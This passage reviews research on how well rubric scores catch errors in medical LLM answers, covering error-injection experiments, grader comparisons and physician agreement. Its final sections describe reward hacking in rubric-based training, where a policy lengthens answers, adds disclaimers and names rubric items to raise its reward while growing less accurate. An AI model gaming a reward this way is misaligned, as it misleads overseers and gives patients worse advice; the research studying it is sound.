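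Small inconsistencies in grading can add up across a rubric. Suppose the grader marks the two versions differently on 2% of the criteria that the error doesn't affect. With $n$ such criteria, the chance of at least one difference is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 4% for two criteria and 20% for eleven, roughly the average rubric lengths in HealthBench Professional and HealthBench. If half the differences favor the altered answer, it scores higher by accident in about 2% of pairs with two criteria and 10% with eleven. The observed figures were 3.7% and 11.2%. The 2% rate is an assumption, but this rough calculation shows that the grader would not have to be very inconsistent to produce the reversals.

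On HealthBench, the original response scored higher than the version with the error in 31.1% of pairs and lower in 11.2%. Suppose the error did not cause any of the differences where the original scored lower, and that the same is true of an equal number where it scored higher. Then the error itself lowered the score in only about 20% of pairs.

Some errors might also earn points. For example, an invented study could satisfy a criterion that asks for supporting evidence. Consistent with this, individual criteria relevant to fabricated evidence had an AUROC of 0.475, slightly below chance, but there were only 27 of them and the result is compatible with no effect.

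### More criteria, fewer ties

HealthBench Professional has far fewer criteria per conversation than HealthBench and far more ties, so longer rubrics look like an obvious remedy. Farrow and colleagues checked this within HealthBench by sorting the conversations into five groups by rubric length. They combined the errors from three injection models to have more pairs in each group:

| Criteria in the rubric | Paired AUROC | Original scored higher, ties excluded |
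|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | 0.573 | 87.8% |
| 6–10 | 0.625 | 79.4% |
| 10–13 | 0.638 | 81.2% |
| 13–16 | 0.603 | 71.4% |
| 16–31 | 0.597 | 67.8% |

Longer rubrics had fewer ties, but the AUROC was highest in the middle length group. The uncertainty around each AUROC is large enough that the differences may be due to chance. Across individual conversations, the number of criteria had a correlation of −0.314 with the tie rate and 0.010 with the AUROC.

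The split between ties, higher scores and lower scores follows from the two right-hand columns. With 2 to 6 criteria, about 81% of pairs tied, and the original scored higher in 17% and lower in 2.4%. With 16 to 31 criteria, only about 45% tied, and the original scored higher in 37% and lower in 17.5%. With the longer rubrics, the original therefore scored higher more than twice as often, but also scored lower about seven times as often. The AUROC hardly improved because it depends on the gap between these two percentages, which grew only from 15 to 19 points.

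This is expected if most additional criteria are unrelated to the error. Each one gives the grader another chance to mark two identical passages differently, in either direction. On LiveMedBench, too, conversations with more criteria had fewer ties but no higher AUROC. HealthBench Professional rubrics have between one and five criteria, too narrow a range to show a trend.

These comparisons don't show what would happen if a physician added criteria to an existing rubric, because they are between different conversations, and a conversation with 20 criteria may be harder to answer or grade than one with four. Adding a criterion that names the right dose would help catch a wrong dose, but adding ten about tone and structure would mainly add noise.

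### Changing the grader

GPT-4.1 is an older model, so a stronger grader might detect more. Farrow and colleagues had three models grade the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs, using errors that DeepSeek-V3.2 had inserted:

| Grader | Original scored higher | Tied | Original scored lower | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
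| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |

Gemini did better than GPT-4.1 by more than chance would explain. GLM had slightly more successes than Gemini but twice as many reversals. With all three models, the original scored higher in fewer than half the pairs. Ties were the most common result, though only narrowly for GLM.

Gemini's advantage over GPT-4.1 was concentrated in certain types of error. The AUROC rose from 0.512 with GPT-4.1 to 0.780 with Gemini for additional diagnoses (only 41 pairs), and from 0.591 to 0.722 for wrong diagnoses. It rose less for dosage errors, from 0.555 to 0.630, and did not improve for threshold errors (0.549 and 0.539). A more capable grader can apply broadly worded criteria more knowledgeably, but it still marks only the criteria it receives, and those seldom mention a threshold.

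All three graders gave the same result for only 37.7% of pairs, though most disagreements were between a tie and a win or loss rather than between a win and a loss. Taking the majority result for each pair gave an AUROC of 0.638, lower than Gemini's alone.

### Changing the models that write the answers and errors

The choice of injection model made little difference. With o3's answers and GPT-4.1 as grader, the AUROC was 0.599 for errors from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 0.608 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.611 for Qwen3.6-Flash. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from the way one particular model writes errors, although all three were given the same prompts.

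The model that wrote the original answer mattered more. The rubrics penalized errors less reliably in answers from models that scored higher on HealthBench. With errors from DeepSeek-V3.2, the AUROC was 0.608 for answers from o3, whose unaltered answers had an average HealthBench score of 0.61. It was 0.621 for Kimi-K3, a recent general-purpose model that averaged 0.53, and 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model that averaged 0.19.

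Answer length seems to explain part of the difference between models. The median answer was 492 tokens for o3, 266 for Kimi-K3 and 204 for OpenBioLLM-70B, and errors in longer answers lowered the score less often. A longer answer may contain more statements that no criterion covers, which would make an error more likely to go unpenalized. Farrow and colleagues estimate that length explains between 35% and 43% of the differences between models, and they leave the rest open. Three models are too few to establish a trend. But if the trend holds, rubric scores become a poorer guide to accuracy as answers get better and longer, which is also when small differences in score decide how models rank.

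### Inserted and natural errors

The percentages describe errors that a language model inserted on purpose, and natural errors may differ. A model that misunderstands a condition may get the diagnosis, the treatment and the urgency wrong together, so the rubric has several chances to lower the score. It has fewer when an otherwise good answer contains a single wrong number. The experiment measures isolated errors like this, and it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

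The mix of errors is also artificial. Fabricated evidence makes up 23% of the HealthBench pairs because the model could attach an invented study to almost any answer, whereas missed contraindications make up about 2%. Excluding fabricated evidence raises the AUROC per pair from 0.594 to about 0.617. (The 0.594 differs slightly from 0.599 because it weights pairs equally rather than conversations.) Because the average depends on the mix, the results by error type are more informative.

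Nobody verified that the original answers were free of errors. An error outside the edited passage would appear in both versions and not affect the comparison. But if the original was already wrong where the model edited it, the altered version might be no worse, in which case a tie would be correct. It is unknown how often this happened.

To limit costs, Farrow and colleagues used 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, of which 458 yielded at least one usable error. The LiveMedBench sample was entirely in English, and emergency referrals made up 15.3% of it, compared with 3.1% of the English cases it was drawn from. Urgency is among the topics rubrics cover best, so the extra emergency referrals are unlikely to have made LiveMedBench look worse.

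### Other ways of damaging an answer

An earlier paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), also used pairs of nearly identical answers, in this case to evaluate rubrics that a language model had generated. Each pair contained a reference answer and a version with inserted errors. Without a rubric, the judging model gave many tied scores. Rubrics helped, but even with the paper's own, which did best, the reference answer scored higher in fewer than 40% of pairs. According to Farrow and colleagues, the model that inserted the errors had instructions to contradict the rubric being tested. The low rate is notable because such errors should be easier to penalize than ones written without knowledge of the rubric.

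Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness* (2026), damaged answers on a larger scale, using HealthBench and WildBench, a general benchmark. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random or added irrelevant ones, and measured how the score changed as they altered more of the answer.

Reversing sentences sharply lowered scores on HealthBench, with a slope of about −0.38. If that slope is the change in score between reversing none of the answer and reversing all of it, reversing one sentence in twenty would lower the score by about 0.02 on average. Rubric scores can therefore fall sharply when an answer is wrong throughout, yet stay the same in most cases when a single statement is wrong.

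Irrelevant additions had much less effect. On the two benchmarks, Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by even a quarter. The summary of *RubricRobustness* describes this as a failure to penalize filler. Off-topic text is a nuisance but usually not dangerous, so a small penalty may be reasonable. But a dangerous addition can go unpenalized for the same reason. Adding a sentence doesn't remove anything the criteria ask for, so the score falls only if some criterion concerns the new material. In the error-injection experiment, fabricated evidence and additional diagnoses were the two error types that added text and left the original wording almost intact. With HealthBench's standard grader, neither was distinguishable from chance.

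## Criteria shared across conversations compared with criteria written for one

HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria offer some protection against one physician forgetting something important, such as emergency care.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines how physicians apply these criteria and reports results for seven groups of them. The groups include emergency referrals (whether the answer sends someone to emergency care when necessary), context seeking (whether it asks for missing information that could change the advice) and hedging (whether it expresses an appropriate degree of uncertainty). A few of the 34 criteria share the same wording, so there are only 30 distinct texts.

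A shared criterion has to suit the conversation. Rewarding an answer for requesting more details makes sense only if the user left something out. Physicians separately agreed on labels for some conversations, including whether the user had given enough context. Such labels can show which conversations a criterion suits. Borgohain and Mariathas do not describe how the physicians settled on the criteria, or how many had to agree.

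Consensus criteria appear 8,053 times across all the rubrics, or about 1.6 times per conversation. The other 49,184 criteria are conversation-specific, so consensus criteria make up 14.1% of the total.

### Which kind penalizes errors better

In the error-injection experiment, Farrow and colleagues found that conversation-specific criteria did better than consensus criteria, with a paired AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.54, though both figures are low.

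The advantage of conversation-specific criteria comes from those that name the fact the inserted error changed. Conversation-specific criteria on unrelated subjects were barely better than chance, which may make them slightly less useful than consensus criteria.

Farrow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes. A specific criterion requires the answer to state that the immune system attacks the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas, while a generic one requires only that the answer be factually correct. If an answer blames a sugary diet, a grader using the specific criterion only has to compare the answer with the stated cause. A grader using the generic criterion has to pick out the claim, decide to check it, and have enough medical knowledge to recognize that it is false.

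Consensus criteria are narrower than "factually correct", but most still call for judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models divide the 30 texts into 74 requirements and classify each one. By majority vote, 70.3% were normative, meaning they concern how good something is, and the rest were factual or procedural. The models agreed only moderately, individually classifying between 71% and 91% of the requirements as normative.

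Criteria that call for judgment also produce less consistent marks. Farrow and colleagues compared the marks three graders gave to the same altered HealthBench answers. The table shows how often each pair of graders agreed, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Graders compared | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
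|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (0.31) | 87.6% (0.75) |
| GPT-4.1 and GLM 5.2 | 80.4% (0.44) | 87.9% (0.76) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 | 82.1% (0.61) | 91.1% (0.82) |

Consistent marks don't help to catch an error, however, if the criterion doesn't concern it.

### The MedHallu experiment

HealthBench's two kinds of criteria differ in subject as well as wording, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of specificity. Farrow and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment that kept the errors the same and changed the rubrics. They used MedHallu, a set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible false one.

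MedHallu takes its questions from the titles of research papers and its correct answers from the conclusions of the papers' abstracts. A language model wrote the false answers. Three strong models then tried to detect each false answer, and the number that failed determined whether it was rated easy, medium or hard.

Farrow and colleagues started with 1,000 pairs but removed 510 because the correct answer referred to its own study, with phrases such as "our findings". False answers rarely did this, so a grader could have favored the correct answer because it seemed to be backed by evidence. That left 490 pairs: 134 easy, 161 medium and 195 hard.

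They scored every pair with rubrics at three levels of specificity:

- **Generic:** the researchers wrote one list of 12 criteria and used it for every question. It covers medical accuracy, agreement with guidelines, logical consistency, completeness and similar qualities.
- **Intermediate:** OpenRubrics, a small language model trained to write rubrics, produced about 8 criteria for each question. Its instructions call for universal principles, so the criteria are still fairly general.
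- **Most specific:** RubricHub, a procedure that combines the work of several large models, produced about 29 criteria for each question. Many of them name particular facts that the answer should contain.

Three graders of increasing capability then marked the correct and false answers separately. These are the paired AUROCs:

| Grader | Pairs | Generic | Intermediate | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
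| Qwen3-14B | All | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-14B | Hard | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.736 |
| Llama3-70B | All | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| Llama3-70B | Hard | 0.500 | 0.582 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | All | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hard | 0.641 | 0.580 | 0.792 |

The weakest grader, Qwen3-14B, improved most with specific criteria. With the generic rubric it did worse than chance on the hard pairs, scoring the false answer higher in 46.7% of them and the correct answer higher in 26.2%. Farrow and colleagues note that the false answers in these pairs tend to state errors confidently, which may earn them higher scores from a grader that lacks the relevant medical knowledge.

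GPT-4.1 gained much less overall, from 0.794 to 0.826, and all of its improvement came from the hard pairs. When the most specific rubric replaced the generic one, its score fell from 0.933 to 0.907 on the easy pairs and from 0.863 to 0.798 on the medium pairs. These declines may be due to chance, but they are consistent with the idea that a rubric containing the answer helps little when the grader can already get it right without one.

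With GPT-4.1, the intermediate rubrics did clearly worse than the generic rubric even though a model had written them for the particular question, so specificity alone can't explain the difference. The generic rubric's criteria on factual accuracy and guidelines accounted for most of its performance, while those on relevance and completeness contributed little. The generic rubric therefore directs a knowledgeable grader to look for factual errors, whereas general principles tailored to a question may describe qualities that a false answer can also have. The rubrics also differed in author and length, so the experiment compares three ways of making rubrics without isolating the effect of specificity.

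### What the fact-checking criteria contribute

To find out why the most specific rubrics worked, Farrow and colleagues had a language model classify all 5,633 of their criteria for the hard pairs. It classed 79% as fact-checking, meaning that someone could settle them by consulting a reference source. The researchers then removed these criteria and recalculated GPT-4.1's results:

| Criteria used on the hard pairs | Correct answer scored higher | Tied | False answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
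|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.4% | 3.6% | 19.0% | 0.792 |
| Without fact-checking criteria | 46.7% | 39.0% | 14.4% | 0.662 |

Without the fact-checking criteria, the most specific rubrics did about as well as the generic one, which scored 0.641 on the same pairs. This is good evidence that the facts named in the criteria matter.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because removing 79% of the criteria also shortened the average rubric from about 29 criteria to 6. Shorter rubrics produce more ties whatever their content. A fairer test would also have removed the same number of criteria at random and compared the results.

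The results for individual criteria suggest that the number of criteria played a part. The correct answer alone met 18.5% of the fact-checking criteria and 15.0% of the others, a small difference. Farrow and colleagues report that fact-checking criteria were about twice as likely to distinguish the answers, but that figure excludes criteria that neither answer met. Those made up 73.1% of the fact-checking criteria, since even a correct answer rarely contains every fact on such a long list. The paper's breakdown shows no criteria that only the false answer met, so it is unclear how the false answer could score higher in 19% of pairs, unless some criteria carried negative points.

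The most specific rubrics also had an unusual advantage. RubricHub was given the rest of the abstract from which the correct answer came, so it could write criteria that nearly revealed the answer. Farrow and colleagues also tested a much simpler program that measured how well each answer agreed with the abstract, and it did almost as well as the rubrics. They conclude that rubrics would probably do worse in realistic settings, where no such source is available.

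The same grader reached 0.826 on MedHallu but only about 0.6 on HealthBench, and differences between the two datasets help explain the gap. A MedHallu question has one main point, which the false answer gets wrong, and the rubric author knows the right answer. On HealthBench, the error is a small part of a long answer, and the physician had to guess in advance which facts an answer might get wrong.

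### How far physicians agree on consensus criteria

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each judgment, a physician marked whether an answer in a conversation met a consensus criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, answer and criterion, and at least two physicians judged each case.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians who each did so at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The actual disagreement was about 64% of what chance would produce.

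The rate was 19.2% for hedging, 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for context seeking. Physicians evidently find it easier to agree that an answer should ask for missing information than to agree on whether a particular answer has asked for enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance in the marks by source:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
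| Which physician applied it | 2.4% |
| Everything else, which they attribute to the individual case | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that few physicians are consistently strict or lenient, so replacing the harshest ones would barely reduce the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers that both physicians recognized, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. By a rough calculation, disagreement accounts for about 60% of the total variance, and agreed differences between criteria and answers account for the rest. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. That rate was about 0.22, so the variance within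 cases is about 0.11, compared with a total of 0.18.

The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement among physicians, depending on the method of analysis, so rewording the worst criteria would probably help only a little. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% when the labels recorded no uncertainty. When the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Even so, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

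The main limitation is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians. When the two disagree, there is no majority, and the data can't show whether one made a mistake or the case was debatable. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data also can't show how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves.

These judgments also help check GPT-4.1's grading. It agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. But the judgments cover only consensus criteria, so this check leaves out the conversation-specific criteria, which make up 86% of the total.

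A "consensus" criterion is one that several physicians agreed was worth looking for. This is an advantage over one physician's opinion, particularly for things that matter in many conversations, such as sending people to emergency care. But physicians may still disagree on whether a given answer meets the criterion, and the 34 criteria may not cover the facts on which a particular answer depends.

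### A theorem about fixed criteria

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against shared criteria in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics. They claim that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric tracks true quality approaches zero, however carefully it is designed, and that only criteria that vary with the task can avoid this.

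They base the claim on a theorem that Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues proved in *CARMO* (2024), a paper on generating new criteria for each prompt. The theorem starts with a list of $n$ criteria, $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each of which assigns a number to every combination of prompt and answer. True quality, $R$, also assigns a number to every combination, and it must vary. A scoring formula tries to predict $R$ from a weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant. The theorem is that for any finite list of criteria, there is some $R$ for which

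$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i - \beta\right)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The left side is the smallest average squared error that any choice of weights $\alpha_i$ and constant $\beta$ can achieve. The right side is the error from ignoring the criteria and always predicting the average quality. Since the two are equal, no weighting of the criteria predicts this $R$ better than the average does. The proof constructs an $R$ that is uncorrelated with every criterion, which is possible because a finite list captures only a limited number of the ways answers can vary.

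Suppose the only criterion for the neck-strain conversation is whether the answer lists the warning signs, and half of all answers do. Suppose also that half of the answers that list the signs give a safe dose, as do half of those that don't. If true quality depended only on the dose, scores on this criterion would be unrelated to quality.

The result changes if quality depends equally on the dose and the warning signs. If an answer earns one point for each, its total score has a variance of 0.5. Knowing whether the answer lists the warning signs reduces the prediction error to 0.25, and this criterion's correlation with quality is about 0.71. The rubric still misses every wrong dose, but it helps predict overall quality.

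Two of the theorem's assumptions hold reasonably well for clinical criteria. Free-text answers can vary in far more ways than any list can capture, and HealthBench scores each conversation with a weighted sum, as the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't cover a grader that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, although in the example no formula could recover the dose from the warning signs alone.

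The uncorrelated $R$ is much less realistic. The theorem shows that such a measure of quality exists, but not that it resembles clinical quality. For the rubrics to fail completely, good medicine would have to be unrelated to everything on the physicians' lists. But physicians choose criteria they expect to matter to patients, and HealthBench rubrics favored the original answers over the altered ones more often than the reverse.

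Chen and colleagues also claim more than the theorem proves. It contains no probabilities for different tasks or measures of quality, so it can't show that the chance of success approaches zero. Gupta and colleagues are more careful and describe their results as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform poorly in real settings.

The theorem also applies to criteria written for one conversation. Suppose a model generates ten new criteria for every prompt. The mark on the first criterion is still a number that depends on the prompt and the answer, and so are the marks on the other nine. The ten therefore count as a list of criteria in the theorem's sense, and some measure of quality exists that they do not track at all. The same reasoning applies within a single conversation. A physician might write eleven criteria for it, and the safety of the dose may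 be unrelated to all of them.

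## What a model learns when errors carry no penalty

A gap in a rubric can do more damage in training than in testing, because the policy changes in response to the reward. In the neck-strain example, no criterion covered the overdose, so the reward gave the policy no reason to avoid it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied whole training runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward while moving away from the quality that the reward should represent.

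An answer can score higher than it deserves for two reasons. The grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, which a better grader would fix. Or the rubric may omit something important, in which case a better grader wouldn't help, because the score is too high even if the grader marks every criterion correctly.

### The training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts. They went through the set five times and kept 1,391 prompts for testing. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 2,000 tokens each. A parallel set of runs used science questions.

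The criteria came from the collection of about 110,000 prompts and rubrics released with RubricHub. The RubricHub procedure also produced the most specific rubrics in the MedHallu experiment. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had several frontier models write candidate criteria for each prompt, with each model working from a sample answer. A model then merged the candidates and added harder criteria based on what distinguished the best answers. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed had about 26 criteria each, more than twice as many as the average HealthBench rubric.

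None of these criteria carries negative points. Li and colleagues had tried including penalties, but the resulting model scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them. They blamed graders' low accuracy on negative criteria and left the penalties out. The reward is then the share of the available points that an answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the HealthBench formula. A false statement can lower this reward only by making the answer fail a positive criterion, such as one requiring that the answer contain no medical errors.

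Mahmoud and colleagues trained one medical model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both graders with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On medical criteria, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time and the strong grader 92.1%.

### When the grader is at fault

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the policy had just begun to receive credit for. With the weak grader, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

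Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak grader made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, when they inferred a claim the answer never made, or when the answer only mentioned the right general topic.

HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak grader, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

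Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward calculated from the panel's marks, and it showed roughly when training with the weak grader stopped helping. It can't reveal a gap in the rubric, though, because it compares the policy with the same policy prompted with that rubric.

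### When the rubric is at fault

To isolate the second fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the answers twice, once by marking the rubric's criteria and once without the rubric.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, and the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. In the appendix counts, which leave out ties, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2% of 432 prompts. On 304 of those prompts, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't. The opposite happened on only eight.

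The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. They saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the ratings:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
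| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges gave the trained model higher ratings for completeness and lower ones for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The drop in factual correctness ratings ranged from 0.55 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 1.11 (Gemini 3 Pro).

A weak grader can't explain the contradiction, since the same three models gave both verdicts. But more than the rubric changed between the two rounds. The rubric-free judges had instructions to count false claims and to score an answer listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. On their scale for factual correctness, a 5 meant one or two incorrect claims and a 3 meant three or four. A model that made three times as many claims as another, with the same proportion wrong, would therefore get a lower rating.

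Counting errors this way is reasonable in medicine, where one wrong dose can hurt someone however many correct statements surround it. But the drop of 0.85 doesn't show that the trained model had less medical knowledge or that its individual sentences were less reliable. Judges also preferred the untrained model partly because they were asked to value conciseness, which the training rubrics rewarded very little.

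Both faults contributed to the loss of quality. In the medical runs, training with the weak grader lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in GPT-5.4's ratings, compared with 0.95 for the strong grader. In the science runs, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Better grading removed more than half of the decline in each case, but quality still fell even though the strong grader was right about most criteria.

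### What the training criteria rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the remaining damage comes from the mix of criteria. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what each one asks the grader to check. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Absence-based criteria require the answer to be correct or free of something unwanted. The last two columns show the share of points earned in each category:

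| Type of criterion | Share of total weight | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
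| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fitted neither group.

The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add because nearly the same sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any answer. The total score rose by 13.5 percentage points. Multiplying each category's change by its weight suggests that disclaimers accounted for nearly 3 of those points, despite carrying only 8.4% of the weight, and specific facts for about 6. By the same estimate, the policy lost only about 0.3 points for getting worse at avoiding unwanted content.

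Some of the gain was real. One criterion in the specific-fact category requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer that meets it contains a true and relevant statement, so meeting a third of such criteria is better than meeting a fifth. But a reward built this way depends heavily on whether the answer includes the listed true statements and hardly at all on whether it also includes false ones.

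### Why adding claims pays

A simple model shows the incentive. Suppose a rubric has $m$ criteria of equal weight and the policy adds one more claim to its answer. The claim has probability $p$ of meeting a criterion that the answer did not already meet, and probability $q$ of being false. Suppose also that each false claim costs $v$ times as much as one criterion is worth. The expected change in the reward is

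$$\Delta R = \frac{p - qv}{m}$$

If false claims carry no penalty, $v$ is zero and the expected change is $p/m$, which can't be negative. The policy therefore gains from adding any claim that might match a criterion, however likely the claim is to be wrong.

Suppose a rubric has 26 criteria, and each extra claim in a response has a probability $p$ of 0.2 of meeting another criterion and a probability $q$ of 0.1 of being false (both values are invented for illustration). On average, ten extra claims would meet two more criteria, which raises the reward by 2/26, or about 0.08, and would add one false statement. The extra claims would lower the average reward only if the penalty for each false statement were more than twice the reward for meeting a criterion.

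Adding the single criterion "the answer contains no incorrect statements" doesn't solve this. An answer can fail it only once, so only the first error loses points. If the original answer had no errors, the ten extra claims have a 65% chance of introducing at least one ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). The expected loss is then 0.65/26, or 0.025, which is less than a third of the expected gain. If the original answer already contained an error, the expected loss is zero.

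The policy in the experiment had probably already lost the factual correctness points on many prompts when training began, since the untrained model earned only 36.2% of those available.

Under this incentive, GRPO leads to longer answers because it reinforces those that earn above-average rewards. Among the policy's 16 answers to a prompt, those with more claims will tend to meet more criteria and so score above the average.

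The policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) call this kind of behavior "verbosity exploitation", though they present their classification as a synthesis of earlier work, not as an established finding.

### How strong the evidence for this mechanism is

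Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether these changes went together on individual prompts. A simple comparison across prompts would mislead, because a hard prompt leads to both more errors and fewer criteria met. They therefore subtracted each prompt's average over the training run and correlated what was left:

| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
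| Answer length | 0.525 | −0.005 |
| Number of claims | 0.439 | 0.004 |
| Number of incorrect claims | 0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria than usual for their prompt tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met, which fits the simple explanation that the policy makes more claims and some of the added ones are wrong. Answers that met more absence-based criteria had slightly fewer errors, so these criteria appear to measure something useful despite their small weight.

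The analysis can't establish the cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty but leaves the trend over time. Length, claims and presence-based scores all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others. A proper test would be to change the mix of criteria, train again and check whether the errors change too, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

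*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the incentive more directly by editing answers and measuring how the reward changed. The answers came from an untrained model responding to 300 clinical cases, and they were scored out of 100 against criteria from RubricHub's medical set. Naming a concrete item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Neither of these last two effects was distinguishable from that of rewording an answer without changing its meaning, which shifted the reward by about a point.

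These edits show what the reward pays for before any training takes place. They don't show which of these opportunities a policy will find.

### The same models on physician-written criteria

RubricHub's criteria came from language models, so the results might reflect how language models write criteria more than any general problem with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. They had the models already trained on RubricHub's criteria answer HealthBench conversations, without training them on HealthBench.

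HealthBench is more balanced, with presence-based criteria carrying 76.1% of the weight and absence-based ones 22.5%. These figures treat a penalty as a criterion that an answer meets by avoiding the unwanted behavior. They are approximate because a language model assigned the categories, and it seems to have misplaced at least one of the printed examples. The model classed a statement that people in the setting have low health literacy as a criterion about style.

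The pattern was the same but weaker:

| Measure | RubricHub prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-based judges prefer the trained model | 86.3% | 67.8% |
| Rubric-free judges prefer the untrained model | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| Change in completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Change in factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Change in conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Change in relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
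| Change in overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Growth in answer length | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |

On a third of 718 HealthBench conversations, the physicians' criteria favored the trained model while the rubric-free judges favored the untrained one. These preferences come from the printed counts, which exclude ties. Presence-based scores rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, while absence-based scores barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%.

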